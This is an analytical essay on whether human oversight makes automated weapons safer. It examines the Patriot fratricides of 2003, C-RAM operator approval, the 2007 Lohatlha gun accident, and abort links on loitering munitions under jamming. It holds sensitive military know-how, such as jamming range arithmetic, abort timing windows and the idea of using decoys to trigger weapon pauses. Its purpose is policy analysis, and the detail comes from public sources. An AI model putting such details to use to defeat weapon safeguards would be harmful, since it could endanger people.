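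*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, traced the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules themselves among the causes. It listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it.

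British commanders asked that every aircraft check its identification friend or foe (IFF) system with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning cover every way the transponder can fail. According to Hawley, American batteries switched their launchers to standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

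### The F-16

In the next incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Scharre's account and Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) both put the incident on 25 March. Scharre counts this as one day after the Tornado loss and Ding as two, because Scharre dates that loss a day later than the British board does.

The Defense Science Board's public summary says that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. It does not explain why the radar locked on or what the crew saw. The crew may have been about to fire, or the launchers may already have been on standby, in which case the F-16 was in no immediate danger. A crew that recognised the aircraft could have dropped the track, but the only person known to have intervened was the pilot, who attacked the friendly battery. Hawley's history mentions no change in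 procedure resulting from the incident.

Ding reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. According to UPI (2003), the Navy pilot Nathan White wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns.

### The F/A-18

White was flying back to his aircraft carrier on 2 April when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to Ding, when Patriot radars were close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like the paths of ballistic missiles.

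At battalion headquarters, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare for an engagement. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready would fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. Hawley believes the seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up White's jet instead. Scharre treats this as possible but unproven. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, citing Central Command's summary of its own investigation, reports instead that two batteries mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The two accounts may be compatible. If the ghost track arose because two radars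 were following White's aircraft, the interceptor may well have been heading towards a point near him.

The director could have left the launchers on standby or put the batteries into semi-automatic mode before making them ready. He could also have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board decided he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted. In *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Ricks (2004) quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying no disciplinary action was warranted.

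Commanders could hold fire by putting the launchers on standby, but the procedure for ending the hold was poor. The order that readied the launchers also fired them, without a separate step in which a person had to approve the target. It would have been safer to return the batteries to semi-automatic mode whenever their launchers came off standby.

After White's death, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Each shot needed specific approval from the Air Force, and ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given. Hawley says the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot launched no more missiles during the campaign, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

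### Did people prevent mass fratricide?

Scharre accepts that people failed to prevent the first wrong shots. In the Tornado case, the automated classification, the IFF and the human approval all failed. But he argues that people kept single errors from growing into mass fratricide, the large-scale killing of one's own side. Without human intervention, Patriot would have fired at the next aircraft with the same flight profile and a silent transponder, and Scharre expects that it would eventually have encountered one. He points to the F-16 incident and to training exercises in which batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. He considers the cause of the F/A-18 loss, however, too rare to have recurred.

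The core of this argument is sound, because a faulty fixed rule for classifying tracks stays wrong until someone changes it or stops the machine from acting on it. How many aircraft the halt saved is much harder to estimate, because we can't observe the same war without it. The invasion began on 20 March, and a Patriot shot down the Tornado about three days later. One such loss every three days would have meant ten in a 30-day campaign, but a single event is very weak evidence of a rate. If the risk was constant, the usual 95 per cent range for the campaign runs from less than one loss to about 37. The upper end would be mass fratricide, while the lower end would mean that the halt probably saved nobody from that particular fault.

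Other evidence makes a repeat more plausible than the Tornado loss alone would. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Testers had also known before the war that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to Ding, the Army neither corrected this problem nor covered it in operator training. However, the Tornado loss required a dead transponder, missing codes and an unlucky descent at the same time.

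Scharre writes that human operators quickly regained control and stopped the system. Hawley gives most of the credit to people higher in the chain of command. Commanders ordered the launchers onto standby, and the Air Force later withdrew permission to fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado had seen only a missile symbol on its screen, so it needed information from outside the battery to learn what it had hit. The order also had to reach the other batteries, which shared the flaw.

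That chain of information and orders is slow. It could work in Iraq because Patriot fired only when an aircraft met its criteria, so days might pass between errors. The case therefore supports human intervention as a safeguard against errors that recur slowly across many units, but it offers little evidence about whether a crew can halt a rapid burst from its own battery, because neither fratricide developed into one.

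The F/A-18 was lost ten days after the Tornado, under the procedure that commanders had adopted in response to the first loss. The second loss had a different technical cause, so it is compatible with Scharre's claim that standby contained the earlier fault. But it shows that a halt gives no protection once somebody lifts it for a false alarm. The later withdrawal of firing authority was more thorough, but it left troops less protected against real missiles. The coalition was worried about chemical warheads, and even one more Iraqi launch could have done serious harm under that restriction.

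Scharre's comparison also favours human intervention because it shows only the danger of removing the ability to halt Patriot while leaving everything else as it was in 2003. A military that knew it could not halt the system might have narrowed the criteria for identifying missiles, limited the hours of operation or kept its aircraft out of range. A system with strict limits set in advance might have shot down fewer friendly aircraft than the supervised Patriot did.

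Successful interventions are less well documented than failures, because a shootdown leads to an inquiry and a prevented launch usually does not. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who was with a Patriot crew when a representative of Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war. These accounts suggest that people may sometimes have prevented even a first error, but nobody has published a count of such cases to compare with the two shootdowns.

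### Crews trained to trust the machine

Hawley argues that a person at the controls may provide very little supervision, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. According to Scharre, the Army's investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question." In that culture, semi-automatic mode could differ from automatic mode only in requiring an operator to press a button.

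Hawley became involved in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, the commander at the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that people cannot sustain that kind of attention and that the Army should not have planned on it. When the alarm comes, operators have to work out what has been happening before they can judge whether the computer is right. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to do this and decide whether to fire in the same minute.

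The Army had made this harder by reducing its crews' experience and training after the 1991 war. Much of the training consisted of rote drills that qualified soldiers for crew duty without teaching them when to doubt the display. Hawley had warned about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, unpublished at the time. He says a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley is defending his own forecast, but the British board independently found that crews were trained to trust the system and lacked practice with false alarms. The board also described the crew as "fully trained," which supports his point that the Army's standard was the problem.

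Ding doubts that better operators would have helped much, because they would still have had little time and poor information when deciding whether to overrule the computer. He traces the cause to the way the Army bought the Patriot's software. Raytheon won a contract in 1985 to modernise it, and developed it in a fixed sequence, from requirements to design to testing. Soldiers could show how they coped with the system only near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design, so the crews were left to handle its errors.

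His explanation of the flaws is convincing, but he discounts the operators too much in the Tornado case. The British board thought that a short delay would probably have been enough, and a crew with practice in false alarms might have used the minute to question the track. His doubts fit the F/A-18 case better. A director who knew that the batteries were in automatic mode might still have ordered the launch, because his display would have shown a ballistic missile.

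### What changed afterwards

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major system actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, improving data sharing between air defence systems, and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. These three measures reduce the number of wrong tracks that reach a crew, and the board considered them necessary alongside more operator control.

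According to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right and added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system to check its classification of a track. But the courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Ding adds that the military upgraded the software and adjusted the operators' interfaces. The bigger redesign of the displays came late. Shortly before the Army set up its Futures Command in 2018, Defense News described a new visual control system as the first new look in decades.

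The evidence on whether these changes worked is mixed. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems in the system and the training that led to the fratricides. A year later, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for. He gives no numbers, so it is unclear from his account whether such errors had become rarer. Combat results would not have settled the question either, because the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot. Fewer wrong engagements could have resulted from better crews or from the restriction on firing.

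## Guns that fire faster than people react

The Patriot errors of 2003 came days apart, so commanders had time to learn of one and order the other batteries to hold fire, but a rapid-fire gun can do all its damage in a burst of a second or two. During an exercise in South Africa in 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of soldiers before anyone could stop it. The American C-RAM, which shoots down mortar bombs, fires only after an operator approves.

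### What the C-RAM operator approves

The US Army sent C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) to Iraq in 2005 to protect bases, after an urgent request from commanders there. It combines radars and warning equipment with a land-based version of the Phalanx, a gun that navies use against incoming missiles.

Radars first detect a round in flight. Software then confirms the threat, tracks it and warns people in the area where it will land, according to a statement by the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, relayed by Defence Blog. Because C-RAM often guards air bases, it also creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around friendly aircraft, as Scharre explains. The operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the engagement zone, then presses a button. The gun then tracks the round, aims and fires on its own.

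The warning protects people even if the gun never fires, because they can take cover. The no-fire sectors guard against the most foreseeable accident, a burst that hits an aircraft whose position the system is tracking. Scharre thinks software tracks friendly aircraft more precisely and reliably than people could. The operator guards against problems the designers did not foresee, such as a false track that looks like a mortar bomb or a friendly aircraft with no sector around it.

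These checks are most useful if they fail independently. When the Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado, it only repeated the computer's mistake. A C-RAM operator who sees only data from the same radars could also repeat the system's mistake. Scharre doesn't explain how the system recognises an aircraft as friendly. If it depends on a transponder, a broken transponder could remove the sector and leave the operator as the last check.

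The Pentagon's test office, in *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, judged that sensing, warning and interception together had been very effective in reducing casualties. That judgment doesn't show how much the gun contributed, let alone the operator. Scharre's account of the operator's job relies on one C-RAM operator, quoted from an article against a proposed ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He doesn't say how many bad shots operators refused. The design is sensible, but its safety record is hard to judge from this evidence.

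Jensen lists C-RAM among autonomous weapons, while Scharre calls it semi-autonomous because a person approves each target. Anyone comparing safety records needs to know which mode a gun was in, since many similar systems can also fire without waiting for approval.

### The accident at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the army's training centre at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The gun at the right-hand end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung fully left and one barrel fired a burst that hit the next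 gun and killed or injured soldiers along the line.

Reports disagree about how many rounds the gun fired and for how long. The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, reported that it sprayed hundreds of shells in all directions until its magazines were empty. Lekota's published statement describes a much shorter burst, but Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes a different duration from the same speech. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives a third version, also attributed to Lekota.

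| Account | Rounds | Duration | Implied rounds per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekota's published statement | 15 to 20 | under a second | more than 900 |
| Mail & Guardian | 15 to 20 | one-eighth of a second | 7,200 to 9,600 |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | two seconds | 240 |

Hosken and colleagues put the gun's rate of fire at 550 rounds a minute. Their account of the accident has several errors, but this figure is probably more reliable because they could have looked it up instead of relying on confused witnesses. If the rate is for a single barrel, 15 to 20 rounds took about 1.6 to 2.2 seconds. If it is the total for both barrels, one barrel would have needed about twice as long. Either way, one-eighth of a second is implausible, and the burst most likely lasted between one and four seconds.

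The first reports also said that a female officer risked her life trying to shut the gun down and failed because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. Lekota's statement doesn't mention her. If the burst was as short as he said, she could hardly have reached the controls while the gun was firing. Hosken and colleagues also say that she had gone forward to help clear the jam, and witnesses may have confused this with an attempt to shut the gun down. The official account confirms only one action by the crew and technicians, which was clearing the jam.

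### A broken part, with the gun on manual

ITWeb reported early on that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch, although its spokesman assumed the problem was mechanical. MountainRunner's blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* relayed the software theory and a suspicion that officials had taken shortcuts when they qualified the gun's upgrades.

The military board of inquiry reached a different conclusion in January 2008. It found that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive, according to *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (Semono, 2008). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht reports that the board and the police ruled out a software fault and negligence.

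The gun's autonomy did not cause the accident. The gun can operate under computer control, but that day the crews had set all eight guns to manual, aimed them at targets that people had chosen and clamped the barrels in position. The Lohatlha accident is still useful for judging human intervention because it shows how little time a crew has once a fast-firing gun points the wrong way, whatever made it turn.

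The manual setting may have removed a protection. Lekota explained that in electric mode the barrels move within computerised safety boundaries that the crew sets in advance. In manual mode the crew relied on the clamp. The faulty connection could explain how the gun turned despite the clamp, for instance if the motor engaged by itself, but the published findings don't cover this. It is also unclear whether the computerised boundaries would have restrained a gun with a broken drive.

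Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops appeared to have been missing. End-stops keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc, and he said these would also have cut the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. Young, an outsider, was sure there had been negligence. The board disagreed with him about blame, but his engineering point doesn't depend on who was at fault.

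More of the inquiry's evidence might settle these points. The defence ministry later confirmed that the inquiry's report was complete but treated its contents as sensitive, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, which carried an opposition demand to publish it.

### What a stop control could have done

The delay formula from the first section gives a rough answer. At 550 rounds a minute, a barrel fires about nine rounds a second. The table compares a 20-round burst, the upper official figure, with a runaway that empties a magazine, which Lekota said holds 137 rounds.

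| Time until the gun stops | Rounds fired in a 20-round burst | Rounds fired in a full runaway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 5 | 5 |
| 1 second | 9 | 9 |
| 2 seconds | 18 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 20 (already over) | 46 |
| 15 seconds | 20 (already over) | 137 (magazine empty) |

Someone with a thumb already on a stop button might have halted the gun in half a second and kept three quarters of the rounds from being fired. The five explosive shells fired before then, at a crew 20 metres away, would still have been deadly. A safety officer who first had to understand what was happening, or walk over to the gun, would have been too late to prevent anything.

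A stop control would have been much more valuable in the accident the newspapers first described, because halting a full runaway after five seconds would have left two thirds of the magazine unfired. Such a control can save many lives in a long burst but be useless in a short one, and a crew can't know in advance which it will face.

The better opportunities to prevent the accident came before the first shot. Young's end-stops would have worked without anyone having to react. The crews could have moved out of the line of fire before the repaired gun resumed firing, although Lekota said it was normal drill to keep firing during a repair. The manufacturer could have warned the army about the pins, and an inspection could have found the ten that had sheared. After the accident, the army suspended firing of all its 35-millimetre guns, and the board recommended inspections and a redesign.

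### Tight coupling and the value of a pause

Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in some systems, meaning that they are inevitable if the system operates for long enough, not that they are frequent. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody anticipated. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack for people to step in. At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The emergency cooling could not take over because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The failures and several automatic safety responses happened within 13 seconds.

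The Lohatlha accident involved tight coupling but not much complexity. A worn or broken connection is an ordinary fault, and one in five of the army's guns had sheared pins. The accident is therefore a poor example of one that nobody could have prevented. It fits better with research on high-reliability organisations, which keep accidents rare in dangerous work through training, constant attention to failure and learning from near misses.

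Scharre's example of such an organisation is the US Navy's submarine service, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, it introduced a certification programme with strict controls on design, materials and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that armed forces could apply the same rigour to all autonomous weapons across many services and countries. He is probably right, but an army that can't apply that rigour to a given gun has a reason to keep soldiers out of the gun's arc of fire.

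Approval before firing keeps a false detection from leading directly to a shot. The C-RAM gun waits for its operator's decision, so nobody gets hurt if she spends ten seconds doubting a false track. If a supervisor has only a stop button, the gun keeps firing while she decides. At the Oerlikon's rate, it would fire about 92 rounds in those ten seconds. Requiring approval for each engagement also keeps a mistaken shot at one aircraft from leading automatically to a shot at another.

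However, the pause ends when the operator presses the button. At Lohatlha, the gun turned after people had already decided to fire at legitimate practice targets. A C-RAM gun that started turning uncontrollably after approval would be just as hard to stop, and more careful approval wouldn't help. Mechanical limits on where the barrel can point protect better against that kind of failure.

### Circuit breakers without a person

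Stock exchanges have faced a similar problem with trading algorithms. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes. American regulators found that the crash started when a selling program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs then reacted to the sale and to each other. Prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and researchers still dispute how much each cause contributed.

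Regulators responded with circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when a price falls too fast. Nobody has to notice or understand the fall first. Scharre reports that a handful trip on an average day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. They give people time to look at what happened before trading resumes, though they don't prevent every sudden fall.

A gun could have a similar device that cuts the firing circuit when the barrel leaves its permitted arc, or after a set number of rounds. At Lohatlha, an arc cutoff might have prevented every shot. A ten-round limit would have halved a 20-round burst without anyone having to react. Either limit could also stop the gun too early in combat, since a real target may come from outside the arc or take more than ten rounds to destroy.

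Scharre points out that stock exchanges have outside regulators who can stop everybody at once, while in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". This matters most when two sides' automated weapons react to each other, because a military that pauses has no assurance that its enemy will do the same. An enemy that learned which limits make a gun pause might also fire cheap decoys to trigger them, then attack. The objection to pausing is much weaker for a switch that stops a gun from hitting the crew beside it, which any army can fit without anybody else's agreement.

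### When waiting loses the ship

Requiring a person to approve each shot can also be too slow in a saturation attack, when an enemy fires so many rockets or missiles at once that the defenders can't deal with them one by one. In 2016 Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that could switch to a supervised mode for this reason, firing unless someone stopped them. He compares this with fast chess, in which a human player with only 30 to 60 seconds adds nothing to a computer and may introduce errors. The need for such speed also complicates proposals to set a legal minimum decision time.

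In a hypothetical attack, eight missiles approach a ship together and stay within range of its gun for 20 seconds. The gun needs two seconds to destroy each missile, and the operator needs three seconds to approve each target. If the operator can approve a target only after the gun has destroyed the previous one, the gun stops four missiles and the other four hit the ship. If the operator approves the next target while the gun is still firing, it stops six. Fully automatic fire would stop all eight in 16 seconds.

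If a person approved the whole group at once, the gun would also stop all eight missiles, in 19 seconds. This keeps the pause before the first shot but removes the pauses between shots, so one mistaken approval could lead to eight bad engagements. It is still safer than leaving the gun on automatic all day. With nine missiles, however, one would get through because approval takes three seconds.

The delay is less dangerous for soldiers protected by C-RAM than for a ship's crew. The soldiers can take shelter when C-RAM warns them, so a mortar bomb that gets through may hurt nobody, but a crew can't take shelter from the loss of its own ship. The case for automatic fire therefore depends on what the defenders would lose by waiting as well as on how fast the attack comes.

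Militaries can accept this argument and still confine automatic fire to situations where it applies. The supervised systems Scharre describes defend ships, bases and vehicles with people on board or nearby. They target objects such as missiles and vehicles, not people. The controls run through wires, which an enemy can't jam by radio, and the crew can physically disable the weapon if the software stops responding to commands. Physical access works only when a failure lasts long enough for someone to reach the gun safely, as Lohatlha illustrates.

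Commanders can limit automatic fire further to set sectors and to times when an attack is under way or imminent. Allowing it for ten minutes a day instead of 24 hours cuts the time in which a false track could trigger a shot without a human decision by a factor of 144. The risk falls by less than that if friendly aircraft take off to meet the attack. Commanders also need the discipline to switch automatic fire off afterwards, which by Hawley's account the Army lacked with Patriot after the Gulf War.

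The need for speed does not justify automatic fire against people on foot. Scharre notes that attackers run slowly enough that the seconds an operator needs to approve a shot make little difference. A base that needs automatic fire to stop missiles can still require a person's approval before its guns fire on soldiers at the fence.

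## Loitering munitions with and without a way to call them off

A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. By then it may be tens of kilometres from the people who launched it, and they can call it off only if it has a command link that still works. A ship's crew, by contrast, can usually reach the ship's gun, and the gun's controls run through wires.

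### One faulty seeker in four weapons

The first section described Scharre's four anti-radar weapons with the same faulty seeker: the HARM missile, the Harpy loitering munition and two hypothetical drones, only one of which needs a controller to approve each target.

Scharre gives no error rates, but an assumed rate can illustrate how much the results can differ. Suppose each weapon randomly encounters an object that its seeker mistakes for a target, on average once every five hours of searching. The chance of encountering at least one such object in *T* hours is then 1 − e^(−*T*/5). Each drone carries six missiles and flies for 24 hours, and the controller refuses nine out of ten wrong targets.

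| Weapon | Search time | Misleading objects met, on average | Chance of at least one wrong attack | Wrong attacks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 0.015 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 0.5 | 39% | 0.39 |
| Drone with approval | 24 hours | 4.8 | 38% | 0.48 |
| Drone without approval | 24 hours | 4.8 | 99% | 4.4 |

No army would accept a seeker this bad, so only the ratios in the table matter. The HARM and the Harpy can each make at most one wrong attack, and the gap between their risks comes entirely from how long each one searches. Accounting for the area searched would widen that gap, because the HARM looks at a narrow patch of ground and would meet misleading objects less often per minute than the table assumes. A weapon that covers twice as much ground per hour would meet them about twice as often.

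The Harpy carries a single warhead, so it can attack only once, while the drone that attacks without approval can attack several times. This limit offers less protection when an army launches several munitions at once. Six Harpies searching separate areas would make 2.4 wrong attacks on average. If the operators launched them one at a time, they could hold back the rest after the first mistake.

Scharre puts the damage potential of the drone that needs a controller's approval close to the HARM's, because each approval releases only one missile. That is right for a single failure, but over a whole day the drone in the table makes a wrong attack about as often as a Harpy does. To match the HARM, its controller could let through only about three wrong targets in a thousand. The controller could see an image of the target, which may contradict a radar seeker, while the Patriot crew that shot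 down the Tornado had no such image.

Someone launching a HARM has a particular radar in mind and can consider whether it stands in a town, while someone launching a Harpy can judge only whether it is acceptable to attack radars somewhere in a wide area. The Harpy can't return, so launching it is already a decision to use force. But an army could send a reusable drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting, and Scharre warns that a drone which attacks without approval might then start the war. This could happen even if the drone's seeker worked perfectly, because it could destroy a real enemy radar that its commanders did not yet want to attack.

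He also credits UNIDIR researcher John Borrie with pointing out that a weapon can cause trouble without hitting anything. If an armed drone stops responding to commands, friendly forces may have to avoid it as they would a mad guard dog.

### What manufacturers say about aborting

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) describes its Harpy as "fully autonomous and independent" and "Fire and Forget" in a sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), which lists no abort function. The brochure may have omitted one, but Scharre also thought that operators might be unable to recall Harpies in the air. The time at risk may also have grown since he wrote, as a vendor's page, Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, lists missions of up to nine hours. At the illustrative error rate, a nine-hour mission would raise the chance of a wrong attack from 39 to 83 per cent.

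The same company sells munitions that an operator can call off. The Harop also flies for nine hours, but it carries a camera. IAI says in *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* (2025) that a remote operator supervises it and can abort the attack. The operator sits in a control shelter and chooses when to attack, according to IAI's press release. The smaller Mini Harpy combines a camera with a radar seeker.

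In the United States, AeroVironment makes the Switchblade, a family of munitions whose smallest model fits in a rucksack. The company calls its abort a "wave-off". *Flick of a Switch*, a U.S. Department of Defense article promoting the programme that funded the weapon, gives the example of a soldier under fire from a sniper on a roof. The soldier launches a Switchblade, watches its live video, and flies it into the sniper if he is still there or aborts if he has gone.

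| Munition | Endurance | What the company says about stopping an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Up to 9 hours (vendor's figure) | No abort function listed |
| Harop | 9 hours | The operator can abort |
| Mini Harpy | About an hour | Abort and re-attack |
| Switchblade 600 | Over 40 minutes | Abort "at any time", then attack again |

The Mini Harpy figures come from IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025), and those for the Switchblade come from a company announcement, ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). IAI told Janes that the Mini Harpy's operator keeps control "up to the last moment", but it also offers buyers a fully autonomous option, so readers cannot tell from the munition's name whether anyone is watching it.

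These are sales claims. *Multimode Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Miralles, 2015), a patent owned by AeroVironment, is the best source on how an abort works. The aircraft homes on its target automatically until the operator sends a signal to break off. Its processor then switches from homing to searching for a target, the propeller starts or speeds up, and the wings generate more lift than the aircraft weighs, which pulls it out of the dive. Once it has returned to level flight and found a target, the operator can commit it to a second attack. This is a considerable advance on the AGM-130 used over Kosovo, because that weapon's crew could only choose where it crashed.

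An operator can abort only up to a certain point in the dive, because the weapon can reach less ground as it descends. Miralles describes one version in which the abort signal must reach the aircraft at least two seconds before its closest approach to the target. In a related patent, *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, the processor keeps an escape path open while the aircraft homes in on the target. Patents cover possible designs, so two seconds is not necessarily the Switchblade's limit.

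By the formula used for the Kosovo bombs, steering for two seconds at about the acceleration of gravity moves the point of impact by 20 metres. That could save a bystander from a small warhead, but probably not from a large one. If the link delays picture and command by a total of one second, the operator has to act on what the camera recorded three seconds before impact, so no one can spare a person who walks round a corner after that.

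### Why jamming pushes designers away from the link

In Ukraine both armies jam the radio signals that carry a drone's video and its pilot's commands. Jamming becomes more effective as an attacking munition nears its target, because radio power falls with the square of distance and the munition is flying away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers.

Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the munition, and a jammer of equal power stands beside the target. When the munition is 500 metres from the target, the jammer is 20 times closer than the operator, so its signal arrives 400 times stronger. The operator can respond by hopping between frequencies, as the Switchblade 300's link does according to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300B20 Datasheet* (2025). A jammer that has to cover 100 channels at once has only a hundredth of its power for each, so the two signals would be equally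 strong when the munition is 1 kilometre from the target. Within that distance the jammer's signal would be stronger, and a munition flying at 50 metres a second would reach the target in 20 seconds.

The operator's link to the munition tends to fail during the final approach, when the camera's picture is clearest and an abort is most valuable. If jamming cuts the link 20 seconds before impact, it makes little difference that the airframe could still pull out two seconds before impact. The operator may still receive video, because a jammer near the target disrupts commands arriving at the munition more easily than video arriving at the operator. The operator might then see a bus pull up beside the target and be unable to abort the strike.

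A munition that its operator must steer all the way to the target will often miss under these conditions, so designers have added cameras and software that can finish the attack alone. If a person has already chosen a vehicle and the software only keeps tracking it after the link fails, the result resembles a HARM attack, with one known target and little time for things to go wrong. If the software also searches for a new target, the munition becomes more like a Harpy.

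AeroVironment's newer Switchblades have onboard software that detects, classifies and tracks people, vehicles and vessels even when communications are poor, according to Seapower's *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munitions*. They keep the wave-off feature. According to Army Technology, the Switchblade 400 also has a wave-off and a live video link. But a wave-off is a radio command, so it can't reach a munition that jamming has cut off. Knowing that a munition has both onboard tracking and a wave-off doesn't tell us what it does if it loses the link after the operator has committed it to a target.

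A loitering munition could abort an attack without a communications link. In *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle* (2023), a later AeroVironment patent, the aircraft's own processor breaks off the attack when it detects a change in the scene. That could help if a bus pulled up in front of the target. However, smoke can change the image more than a child stepping into a doorway does. Software that reacts to every change would waste munitions, and less sensitive software would miss some people. The camera also can't show that a ceasefire has begun.

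Other designs keep a person involved. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, although the cable adds weight and can snag. Scharre notes that a drone that needs human approval only has to send an image and receive an answer. That takes little bandwidth, so the link is easier to protect than one carrying continuous video, and the controller could sit in a nearby aircraft rather than a distant base.

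### The case against requiring intervention

The strongest military argument against allowing a munition to attack only while someone can call it off is that an enemy could prevent the attack by jamming the link. Jamming would make the munitions useless to an army that obeys the rule but not to an opponent that ignores it. Radio transmissions can also reveal where the operators are, and an enemy could hack the channel that accepts the abort command.

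Devitt finds it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then limit them to meet requirements for human control. She would replace "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about these weapons, with "meaningful human command", in which a commander is responsible for a system without constantly directing it.

Wood (2026) keeps the word "control" but argues that people can exercise it entirely before launch. Soldiers already use anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and self-guided missiles without being able to intervene afterwards. He thinks that requiring human control over every attack would be a disguised ban on autonomous weapons. The requirement would also cover missile defences that must fire too quickly for anyone to approve each shot.

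Wood gives the everyday example of a thermostat, arguing that the person who sets it controls the room's temperature even if she can change the setting only in the morning. If a sick colleague visits in the afternoon and the room is too cold for him, Wood says that she had control but failed to think ahead. Similarly, he says that a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the weapon without knowing exactly where each fragment will go.

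Wood also doubts that having a person present guarantees control. In his terms, someone who presses a button whenever a computer recommends a target has offloaded her will to the machine, while a commander who studies an area, chooses suitable limits and launches a munition nobody can stop may have extended his will through it. The Patriot crews' trust in their displays supports his point about people who defer to the computer.

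### Limits and directives set in advance

The limits Wood has in mind range from hardware to software. A weapon with one grenade can't destroy a large building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. Commanders can choose where and when the weapon attacks, program it to switch off after an hour, load a list of markings it must not attack, or require several sensors to confirm a target.

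He considers an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be. They could also add a camera to help it recognise civilian machines.

Such limits can greatly reduce risk. In the illustrative example, a nine-hour Harpy had an 83 per cent chance of a wrong attack. Restricting it to 30 minutes reduces this to 10 per cent. If its operators also choose an area with a tenth as many misleading objects, the chance falls to 1 per cent. That is well below the 38 per cent for the drone whose controller refuses nine wrong targets out of ten, and jamming the link does not change the Harpy's figure. However, the restricted munition will also find fewer enemy radars.

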